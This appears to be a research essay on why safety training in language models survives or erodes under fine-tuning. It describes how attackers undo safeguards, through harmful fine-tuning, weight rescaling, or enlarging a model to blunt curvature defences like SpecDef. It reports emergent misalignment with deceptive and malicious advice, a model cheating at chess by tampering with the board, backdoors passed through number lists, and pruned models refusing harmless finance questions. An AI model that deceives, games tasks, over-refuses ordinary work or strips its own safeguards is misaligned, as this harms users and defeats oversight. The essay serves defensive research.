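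A network with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. Let y be the only alignment-sensitive direction, with a safety loss of ½λy², and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. Starting from x = y = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training seems at first not to affect y. But x soon grows to about t, and the cxy term then increases y to about ½ct². With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the safety loss is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A developer who checked only the starting gradient would miss the problem, and one who watched only the first few steps might too.

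The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the released model is already optimal for the safety skill in question, though Springer and colleagues say they can weaken it. The theorem also covers only an early stretch of training. The degradation is inevitable only where all three conditions hold, so their phrase "structurally inevitable" is bolder than the theorem supports.

Their experiments support the theory in part. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results when training changed all the weights:

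| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

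Training on a hundred maths problems damaged Qwen nearly as much as training on bad medical advice did, while Llama hardly changed. Some runs did no damage, and Llama scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on maths or dialogue summaries with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

Springer and colleagues confirmed condition 1 by measuring the Fisher matrix, but they did not measure the bending in condition 3 because that would take too much computation. Instead, they computed a score for how far the finished weight change lies along the sensitive directions, weighted by curvature. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, although it missed the specially selected instructions. With LoRA, it did not track harmfulness clearly. They compared only finished runs, so they did not test whether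 damage grows with the fourth power of time.

The score that worked is a measure of overlap with curvature added. The bending is also a kind of entanglement, since it comes from terms such as cxy in which the task and safety weights multiply each other. Overlap therefore still matters under the theory, but overlap at release is the wrong thing to measure because more can develop during training. According to the theory, this later overlap tends to erode safety when the training data is unrelated to safety.

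An example with a single shared weight shows how sharing can both protect safety training and expose it to removal. Suppose a network's capability output is uc and its safety output is us, where u is the shared weight and u, c and s all start at 1. If a harmless task requires the capability output to fall to 0.5, small gradient steps shrink u and c equally, to about 0.71. The safety output also drops to about 0.71, although no training example concerned safety.

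An attacker who trains only on reducing the safety output also reduces capability. By the time the safety output has fallen to 0.1, u and the capability output have both fallen to about 0.32. But if the attacker also trains on ordinary examples, the weights settle at u ≈ 0.79, c ≈ 1.27 and s = 0, which removes safety and keeps the capability output at exactly 1. The shared weight therefore stops only an attacker who leaves out ordinary examples, while a well-meaning user who doesn't think to include safety examples damages safety by accident.

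*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a language model. Harmless fine-tuning increased the curvature of the safety loss in the last layers, where, according to the paper, the model routes harmful requests to a refusal. Refusals fell much more sharply than accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, which fell by only about 10%. For SciQ, curvature in the final layer rose to only about 1.2 times its value before fine-tuning.

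Such damage may be reversible. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models' responses to harmful inputs correlated strongly before and after fine-tuning, even where other behaviour had changed greatly. The paper infers that safety mechanisms survive in less dominant regions of the weights, and proposes to restore them from there. This is an interpretation, because a correlation between responses can't show where in the weights a mechanism is.

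### Same outputs, same features, different speed

As the last section described, Lee and colleagues trained students to match the same oracle, but the students relearned at different speeds. The students' internal features may also have differed. Rosati and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they change only the weights.

Their simplest example is the function f(x) = abx, where a and b are weights and x is either 1 or −1. The attacker wants the output to equal x, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Suppose one released model has (a, b) = (0, 1) and another has (0, 0). Both output zero for every input, which gives no information about the right answer, so by that standard both have forgotten the task completely.

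The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. At (0, 1) it equals (−1, 0), so one gradient descent step of size 1 reaches (1, 1), where the loss is zero. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves. The two releases compute the same function, but the hitting time is one step for the first and infinite for the second.

However, a small change to the weights can make the hitting time finite. If the attacker first nudges the weights to (0.01, 0.01), seven steps of size 1 bring ab to about 0.96. The point (0, 0) blocks one particular attack but would not stop someone free to edit the weights.

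These two releases have different shapes, and no rescaling turns one into the other. Rescaling, which the last section illustrated with the weights u and v, can turn (0, 1) into (0, 0.1). A step of size 1 from there leads to (0.1, 0.1), where ab is only 0.01. In general, doubling a and halving b makes training act as if a's step size were divided by four and b's multiplied by four.

The same rescaling works in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Their attention layers calculate how relevant words are to each other by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by some factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged.

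Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after training it to forget how to tell world news from business news. This training cut its accuracy from 91.7% to about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. In one matched pair of runs, the model needed 280 steps to recover, while a rescaled copy with the same outputs and the same hidden representations in every layer needed 25. This is direct evidence that weights can affect relearning while features stay fixed, though it comes from a single random seed.

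The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that a model must be slow to learn something it has never learned before. A pretrained copy that had skipped the news training reached the target in about 75 steps, compared with an average of 252 for the models that had learned the task and then forgotten it. That copy was less useful, though, because it was also poor at the news categories the other models were supposed to keep. A network with random weights failed to reach the target within 1,000 steps, so general pretraining had apparently made the task easy to learn without teaching it.

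Two models trained on the same examples can also differ in how well that training resists removal, depending on when it happened. When Rosati and colleagues gave a 160-million-parameter model a fixed amount of training on a task, it tended to relearn the task faster if that training had come later in the schedule.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that if rescaling a released model leaves a measurement unchanged, any guarantee based on that measurement must hold for every rescaled copy. For example, if a developer uses the measurement to promise that recovery will take at least 1,000 steps, the promise must hold even for the copy that recovers fastest. Rosati and colleagues apply this to *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same reasoning covers feature-level and function-level entanglement, because query–key rescaling preserves the hidden representations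 and the outputs. Neither kind of overlap can guarantee slow removal unless removal is slow even in the copy where it is fastest.

### Does filtering data really slow an attacker?

The most contested use of this argument concerns *Deep Ignorance*, in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtered model can be compared with an unfiltered counterpart.

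Earlier tests had made filtering look fairly strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the filtered model took about 126 steps to reach 60% accuracy on hazardous biology questions when the attacker used the largest step size tested. Nine versions of a Llama model with other defences took 20 to 66 steps. At a smaller step size, the filtered model had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The filtered model and the Llama versions had different base models, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

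Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered model with its own unfiltered counterpart, and used rescaling to speed up one and slow down the other. Each result below combines three runs of 293 updates:

| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scaling | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 225 | 42.7% |
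| Filtered, original scaling | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 125 | 54.0% |

Rescaling alone therefore made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though it computed the same function as before and had seen all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once we account for parameterization.

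The table does not fully support that conclusion. By their own reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, but they reported a sped-up run only for the filtered model. Rescaling recovered about nine of the original fifteen points of difference on new questions, which left the filtered model six points below even the original unfiltered model. With 100 test questions and three runs, the remaining six points could be noise or a real benefit of filtering.

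The speed measurements are also coarse, because Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy only every 25 updates. The original gap between 125 and 150 updates is a single checking interval. The slowdown to 225 updates is much larger and appeared in all three runs. Rosati and colleagues limit their claim to these runs and this training budget, and 293 updates are too few to establish what would happen over thousands. The Deep Ignorance team does not appear to have published a reply.

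Even if these objections are right, a gap in relearning speed between a filtered and an unfiltered model doesn't show that missing knowledge caused it. The two models may also differ in how their weights are scaled, which has nothing to do with what they know.

### A gradient cosine that changes sign

Rescaling changes the gradient cosine, a common measure of weight-level entanglement, but not feature-level or function-level measures. The following calculation is not from any of the papers, though it uses the same query–key rescaling as Rosati and colleagues.

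Let q be a query vector and k a key vector, and suppose that the network depends on them only through the matrix M = qkᵀ. Start with q = k = (1, 0). Suppose that the gradients of the safety loss and the capability loss with respect to M are

S = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and C = [[0, 0.5], [−1, 0]].

Fine-tuning changes q and k, so we need the gradients with respect to them. By the chain rule, a gradient S in M becomes Sk for q and Sᵀq for k. Listing the two entries for q and then the two for k gives

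g = (0, 1, 0, 1) for safety and h = (0, −1, 0, 0.5) for capability.

Their dot product is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and their lengths are √2 and √1.25, so the cosine is −0.5/1.58 ≈ −0.32. An attacker who moves along g to undo the safety training would slightly improve the capability.

Now double q and halve k. M is the same, every output is the same, and so are S and C. But the gradients with respect to the vectors become

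g = (0, 0.5, 0, 2) and h = (0, −0.5, 0, 1).

The dot product is now −0.25 + 2 = 1.75 and the cosine is about +0.76, so the same attack would now damage the capability. By this measure, the model has gone from no protection to a good deal of it, though its behaviour has not changed.

Other scalings give different results. If q grows by a factor r while k shrinks by the same factor, the dot product is r²/2 − 1/r². This is zero at r ≈ 1.19, so stretching q by about a fifth and shrinking k to match is enough to make safety and capability look unrelated. The cosine approaches 1 as r grows and −1 as r shrinks towards zero, and it takes every value in between.

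The cosine in terms of M is −0.32 at every scaling, so using it would avoid the ambiguity. But ordinary fine-tuning moves q and k, so the cosine in M doesn't describe what an ordinary attack would do. The cosine in q and k describes the attack's first step, but only for the scaling the model has when the attack starts.

This matters for defences such as SEAM, which deliberately couple the two gradients, because an attacker could rescale the model before training it. The example shows that a positive cosine at release is not a guarantee, and that two papers can report different amounts of entanglement for models that behave identically. It doesn't prove that a rescaling attack would succeed, because it has only four weights, its gradients were chosen to make the effect large, and a cosine describes one training step rather than a whole run.

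### Slowing the attacker on purpose

If the shape of the loss governs removal, a defender could try to give the loss a shape that makes safety training hard to remove. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* considers several ways to do this. A defender could trap the attacker in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find. Moving the weights far from any harmful solution has worked badly in practice, because a pretrained model is already close to solutions for most tasks. The most promising option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

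High curvature slows training by forcing the attacker to take small steps. If the loss has curvature L along some direction, a step size above 2/L overshoots the minimum by more each time, and training diverges. Suppose the largest curvature is 10,000 and the attacker needs to move along a direction with curvature 1. The step size has to stay below 0.0002, so each step removes at most 0.02% of the remaining error, and cutting the error to a tenth takes at least 11,500 steps. Without the sharp direction, a single step of size 1 would remove the error.

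The paper's method, SpecDef, greatly increases how strongly a few layers stretch their inputs and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by about one point at most. Once the stretching was strong enough, harmful fine-tuning made the model collapse at every step size tested, including on a model with 20 billion parameters. Optimizers designed to cope with high curvature didn't overcome the defense either. Weak stretching could backfire by making training faster.

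SpecDef blocks harmful training without tying safety to any capability, which is strong evidence that a safeguard can resist ordinary fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to entanglement.

But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* also proves that an attacker can weaken this resistance by enlarging the model. If M is the largest stretching factor in any layer, an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce it to the k-th root of M. A factor of a million falls to a thousand when the model doubles in size, and to a hundred when it triples. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that slow convergence, under standard assumptions about the network. The paper therefore distinguishes preventing accidents, where slowing convergence can help, from security against a determined attacker, where it offers limited protection.

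Preventing accidents raises a different difficulty, because SpecDef slows training on all data, including for a user who wants to adapt the model to maths problems. Later work therefore tries to make the loss hard to optimize only on harmful data. Rosati and colleagues mention a companion paper on controlling curvature for particular data distributions. Its guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

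Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use plateaus alongside curvature. On a plateau the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient gives an attacker little to follow. They turned to plateaus partly because estimating the Hessian of a large model takes too much computation. They report that their models resist harmful fine-tuning and relearning after unlearning, and that users can still train them for ordinary purposes.

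*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* questions simply flattening the loss, because a flat landscape lets the attacker take larger steps safely. Rosati and colleagues trained a small news classifier from several starting points with identical outputs but gradients of different sizes. It typically recovered after one update with full-scale gradients and after 306 with gradients one-fiftieth as large. For this classifier, the mathematics shows that a larger step size would cancel the delay exactly. Larger steps cannot move the attacker off a plateau with no gradient at all, such as the point (0, 0) in the network with two weights, but a small nudge can.

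Real plateaus could be harder to leave than these, since they can be wide and extend along many directions at once. A proper test would let the attacker choose the step size, move the starting point and rescale the weights before the count of updates starts.

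## The case that one shared structure governs both

On a third view, the split thesis is wrong because the same internal structure may produce both tamper resistance and value generalization. The structure that lets a value guide behavior in many situations would then also determine how much training it takes to remove that value.

The view has two versions, which make opposite predictions about how hard safety training is to remove. In the *deep version*, many skills depend partly on the same value. Honesty, for instance, might help a model check its own calculations and notice when a test has failed. Such a value would show up in almost all of the model's behaviour, and an attacker would have to undo it in many places, damaging useful skills in the process. In the *compact version*, many behaviours depend on one small thing, such as a feature for the kind of character the model is playing.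 The value would still show up almost everywhere, but one small change to that feature would alter all of those behaviours at once.

Suppose researchers took a dozen values in one model and measured how far each generalizes and how long it takes to remove. The deep version predicts that the broadest values take the longest to remove, and the compact version predicts that they take the least time. If the split thesis is right, breadth need not predict removal time at all. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, so the evidence comes from experiments in which a small change to a model has unexpectedly wide effects.

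### One number behind both properties

A small example shows how breadth and ease of removal could have a common cause. Let a model's conduct in situation i be

bᵢ = km + rᵢ

where every situation uses the weight m, only situation i uses rᵢ, and k is a frozen weight that sets how strongly m acts. Higher scores mean better conduct, and the model starts at zero everywhere. An attacker trains it towards a score of −1 in situation 1 alone, using the loss ½(b₁ + 1)².

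The gradient for m is k times as large as the gradient for r₁, and each unit of change in m changes the output by k units. A share k²/(k² + 1) of the damage therefore goes through m and appears in every other situation. With a step size of 0.05 and k = 1, half of the damage spreads, and the attacker needs 22 steps to get within 0.1 of the target. If k is 3 instead, 90% of the damage spreads, and the attacker needs only four steps.

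That is the compact version, and the deep version differs in that the model also needs m at its present value for a skill the attacker wants to keep. The attacker then has to leave m alone and retrain r₁, r₂ and the rest one by one, so removing a value that applies in a hundred situations takes training in a hundred situations.

The example is also a problem for the split thesis. A network with k = 3 and m = 1 has the same outputs as one with k = 1 and m = 3, but the same narrow training spreads 90% of its effect in one and 50% in the other. So how far a newly trained behavior spreads can depend on the weights even when the outputs are identical.

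### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Owain Evans, who worked on the study, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a model that had learned to write code with security holes also became deceptive and gave malicious advice. In one example it praised the Nazis, although the training data contained none of these other behaviours.

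Emergent misalignment concerns both properties. A small amount of training on code made the model behave badly, so its good conduct had little tamper resistance. The model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, so its good conduct in all those conversations must have depended on something that the training on code could change.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the shared structure in the model's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in many domains produces emergent misalignment, as does reinforcement learning, and that it occurs even in models without safety training. The paper traces it to features for misaligned characters, especially one it labels a "toxic persona". The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while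 the model runs. Steering could push the model towards misalignment or away from it without changing any weights.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break activations down into features, to compare each model before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of their answers, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rate of misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination.

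### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on a few thousand examples of bad code can change its whole character, when it could just learn to write bad code. Evans's explanation is that a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant. The pre-training data contains plenty of characters who are bad in many ways, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when writing Python, so a generally bad character is a more probable fit to the examples. Evans adds that this isn't a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

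Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues make the same claim in the title of a 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes a possible mechanism. Earlier studies had found shared directions in models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created those directions. This paper extracts the directions for a persona before any misaligned training, and argues that the training then uses them.

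Other experiments suggest that the path exists in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted how well aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and didn't find a convincing one.

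*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much exposure models had to a misaligned variant of their tasks in pre-training, then trained them on that variant for eight steps in one domain. To measure how far this narrow training spread, the paper divides how often the variant appeared in other domains by how often it appeared in the trained one. On a hard task, the training spread further in models with more pre-training exposure, with the ratio rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, the ratio stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31.

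### Is the change as easy to undo?

If one feature controls the misalignment, resetting that feature should undo it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data is unrelated to alignment. This looks like strong support for the compact version, since the misalignment is both broad and easy to remove.

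Some of this ease may be an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was mainly because the responses in the two datasets differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper calls emergent misalignment brittle and finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature, which is a problem for any account that relies on a single persona feature.

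Evans describes another way removal can look more complete than it is. His team trained a model on a set of mostly normal recipes, mixed with some for fish or seafood dishes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model behaved well on ordinary tests. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Corrective fine-tuning often had a similar result, with the misconduct disappearing in general but returning when a prompt resembled the original training data.

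The network with a shared weight shows how this could happen. After the attack with k = 3, conduct is −1 in situation 1 and −0.9 everywhere else. Suppose a developer then trains good conduct in situation 2 until its score returns to zero. Most of the repair comes from the change in m, so situation 3 recovers to −0.09 without any training there. Situation 1 recovers only to −0.19, because r₁ still holds part of the original damage. A developer who tested only situations 2 and 3 would think the model was almost repaired.

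The compact version is too simple if it means that everything depends on the shared feature, because narrow training seems to change something local as well. That local change can survive a repair, so tests of how long a disposition takes to remove need to include the situations in which the model learned it.

### What the split thesis can say about emergent misalignment

A defender of the split thesis can accept nearly all of these findings. Steering changes behavior in many situations without changing the weights, and activations recorded before fine-tuning predict where the misconduct will appear. Both results support the claim that features determine how widely a disposition generalizes. The number of training steps is a separate matter, and none of these studies compared models with the same features but different weights.

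The reply weakens part of the split thesis, though. If the broad solution is easier to learn because a suitable feature already exists, then features affect how fast a model learns as well as how broadly it generalizes. That is consistent with the thesis's claim about generalization, but like the work on relearning, it is evidence against the claim that weights alone govern removal.

Emergent misalignment is also better evidence of how models lose good values than of how they extend them. Evans expects narrow training on good behaviour to spread too, which he calls emergent alignment. But he points out that almost any broad shift towards bad character is harmful, whereas developers want a specific kind of good conduct and need it to be extremely reliable, because one failure in a thousand conversations would affect a huge number of people.

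### A small set of weights behind many harms

The most direct search for a shared structure in the weights comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They wanted to know whether a model's ability to write malware, hate speech and instructions for violence depends on the same weights. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, meaning models whose refusals had been bypassed, and gave each weight W the score

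I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. To a first approximation, setting W to zero changes the loss by −I. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model produce the answer. The researchers made a similar ranking for ordinary instructions, removed from the harmful list any weight that ranked high on the ordinary one, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers deleted only about 40,000 to 80,000 of a model's eight billion weights, or 0.0005–0.001%. This sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, including one that disables refusal. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar magnitude did almost nothing. Deleting weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm, so these abilities depend partly on the same weights.

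Scores on general benchmarks changed little, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more often. Llama-3.1-8B refused 70% of a set of harmless finance questions, up from 2%. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so they lost much less of their knowledge about harm than of their ability to act on it.

Alignment training seems to create this separation. Orgad and colleagues could cut harmful answers by 92% in the aligned Llama model, but by only 48% in its pre-trained counterpart, when they allowed a loss of at most five percentage points on a trivia test. They also tested OLMo-3-7B after successive stages of training, with refusal disabled and a loss limit of ten points. They could cut harmful answers by 38.5% after training on demonstrations and by 94% after training on preferences. So the structure was fairly deep after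 pre-training and became more compact as developers made the model safer. The researchers caution that only a controlled experiment could show which part of the training was responsible.

Using the same method, the researchers also found abilities that fit the deep version. When they deleted the weights most responsible for factual knowledge, harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to the loss of knowledge, so they couldn't separate the two. As they deleted more of the weights Llama uses to detect harmful requests, its detection, trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed together. In a Qwen model, they could remove detection while leaving other abilities mostly intact. One model can therefore contain both kinds of structure, and the same ability can be deep in one model and compact in another.

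These results come from deleting weights, which is different from asking how much training an attacker needs. Orgad and colleagues tested that in two ways. They fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, because such training is known to weaken refusals. Harmfulness afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| Model | Not pruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
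| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Pruning protected Llama well but the largest Qwen model only weakly. Even that small benefit is uncertain, because each model had three runs and the standard deviation for the pruned 32B model was 0.042. In other tests in the paper, harmful abilities became easier to separate as Qwen models grew, so a clean separation at release apparently doesn't guarantee separation after further training.

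In the other test, fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though they were often vaguer and less useful than an unpruned model's. Pruning had suppressed many kinds of harm at once with a small edit, and a little training brought most of them back, which is roughly what the compact version predicts.

### One shared structure, or several?

If a single structure controlled misconduct in general, deleting the weights for harmful answers should also prevent emergent misalignment. It did so only occasionally, and Orgad and colleagues treat answering harmful requests and emergent misalignment as distinct problems. A model that helps a criminal on request won't necessarily volunteer malicious advice to someone who says they're bored.

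The researchers then looked for the weights behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, used its answers to score the weights, and deleted the highest-scoring ones from the original model. When they fine-tuned this pruned model on the same bad advice, it learned to give that advice as readily as the unpruned model had, but the misbehavior spread much less to other topics. In most cases, deleting weights found with one kind of advice also limited the spread from another.

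This result is harder for the split thesis to explain than anything else in the paper. Before fine-tuning, the pruned model performed about as well as the original on most benchmarks. It then learned the narrow task equally well but generalized differently, so a model's behaviour at release didn't determine how far the effects of later training would spread. A defender can reply that weights produce features, so deleting weights may have deleted a persona feature too. That reply is fair for the experiments on harmful answers and harder to make here, but it can't be ruled out because the researchers did not check whether the persona features had survived. Until someone does, we can't tell from this result whether the weights matter in their own right or only through the features they produce.

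It also counts against the simple forms of the common-structure view. The narrow behaviour and its spread depended partly on different weights, since the researchers could remove one and leave the other. This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no separate linear subspace, because scattered weights can matter without forming one. Refusal depended on five to seven consecutive layers, but the harmful-answer weights were scattered, and no block covering a quarter of the layers reproduced the effect of deleting them. A structure can therefore need few weights and still extend over much of the network.

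### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

*Subliminal learning* gives the best reason to think that weights matter for how values spread. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In their main experiment, a teacher model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out anything related to owls.

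The student learns the teacher's trait mainly when both start from the same base model. If the meaning of the text carried the trait, any competent student should learn it, so the numbers must contain something that only a closely related network can pick up.

There is a simple mathematical reason why shared starting weights could help. Suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by Δ from the common starting point. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the number prompts. If the student trains to match the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is

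η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So whatever the prompts are about, imitating the teacher never begins by moving the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it a little closer. A student from another base model has different weights, so Δ has no particular meaning for it.

But this can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, because the student may become more like its teacher in other respects. It also assumes that the teacher has been fine-tuned. A teacher instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student before training, so Δ is zero and the two differ only in their activations.

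### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the activations in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's average activation, and called this shift v_teacher. They then trained the student on the teacher's numbers, measured how its activations had shifted without any such instruction, and called this shift v_student. The cosine between the two shifts rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on ordinary numbers.

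They then tested whether these directions caused the effect. Adding v_student to an untrained model made it express the preference. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the preference. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students learned almost nothing about the animal.

The theory also explains which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference tended to pass to the student if steering alone could produce it (correlation 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

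On this account, shared starting weights matter because they give teacher and student the same features. A direction that represents "owl" in one model may represent nothing in another, so its traces in a list of numbers wouldn't help the other model learn about owls. To check this, the researchers measured whether steering a model toward a trait made it better at predicting text from a model with that trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but steering with directions taken from an OLMo model worsened predictions of numbers written by a Qwen model.

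Subliminal learning seemed to show that values spread through weights, but a single feature carries much of the effect, which gives defenders of the split thesis the reply they need.

Yet some of the same experiments suggest that the weights matter. Subliminal learning appeared when the researchers trained small added matrices with LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the optimizer. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, passed on the preference, while plain gradient descent did not, despite reaching a similarly low training loss. Blank and colleagues found that a small fraction of the weights had very large gradients, which drowned out the weak signal along v_teacher unless the optimizer scaled them down. They mention that other researchers got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning it, but Blank and colleagues couldn't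 reproduce that result.

So students with the same starting model, features and data could end up with different values because training moved their weights differently. A feature may carry the trait, but whether the student acquires it depends on the path training takes. Rescaling the weights also changes that path, as the last section showed for tampering.

### Skills that a single vector doesn't capture

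Animal preferences are simple, and a single vector might not be enough for more complicated traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) replaced the teacher's instructions with a trained steering vector. This made transfer stronger, but a topic could still transfer well in one run and not at all in another. The researchers could sometimes recover the vector from the data, but in early tests this failed when the teacher's bias came from a prompt.

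*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge. The researchers taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task so arbitrary that no model could have seen it before. Each question gave four whole numbers and asked for four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this well. It then continued lists of words and answered unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and every word connected with the task from its outputs.

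A student trained on this text explained 38% of the variation in the right answers, compared with 92% for the teacher. A simple linear formula explains 27%, so the student had learned something about the function's shape. Transfer worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. A student trained on just the words the teacher produced learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function.

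Dubiński and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly on the task. It matched the student on whole numbers, explaining 39% of the variation, but when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's figure fell to 11% and the student's only to 29%. The result was similar for counting letters, where the best student improved from 27% to 60% accuracy and the best vector reached 49%. On counts above the range used in training, the student got 11% right and the vector got none. The same letter-counting data did not help a student from a different base model, although that model could learn the task when trained on it directly.

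In these two tasks, the vector reproduced what the student could do on familiar inputs but missed much of how the student generalized. This matters because features are supposed to govern generalization.

More worrying traits transferred as well. One teacher had a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its lists of numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, a steered teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. These two results are less of a problem for the steering-vector account, because a single vector produced the chess teacher's behaviour and, in one variant of the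 backdoor experiment, the backdoor.

A defender of the split thesis can answer that one vector added at one layer is a very narrow definition of a feature. Dubiński and colleagues applied their vector only at the last word of the prompt. A skill might need several features that respond to the input and sit in different layers, and shared starting weights would still matter only because they give both models the same features. This may well be right. But everything a model does passes through its activations, so if a feature can be any pattern of activations, no experiment could count against the claim that features govern generalization. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to identify the features before training and predict from them alone how far the trained behaviour will spread.

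## Safeguards built to tie safety to capability

In the models discussed so far, any overlap between safety and capability arose by accident during training. Some developers now tie the two together on purpose, so that an attacker who trains away a safeguard also loses useful capabilities. These safeguards are a better test of whether overlap protects safety training, because a developer can train the same model with and without the tie and attack both versions.

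Developers have tried three designs. A *slowing* design makes harmful training take more steps or data. A *collapse* design prepares the model to break down under harmful fine-tuning. A *coupling* design makes the gradients of the harmful and benign losses oppose each other, so that a training step towards harm also reduces ordinary competence.

Only coupling is weight-level entanglement in the strict sense, because it directly changes the angle between the two gradients. A collapse design may couple the gradients as a side effect. A slowing design doesn't need them to overlap, as SpecDef showed by stretching a few layers.

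### The first self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to make a released model such a poor starting point for a harmful task that an attacker might as well begin with random weights. Despite the name, their model doesn't break down under attack, so it belongs with the slowing designs. They measured the attacker's advantage as

E = max M(released model, n examples) − max M(random weights, n examples)

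where M is the score on the harmful task after fine-tuning, and each maximum runs over the training settings the attacker tries. If E is zero or less, pre-training has given the attacker nothing.

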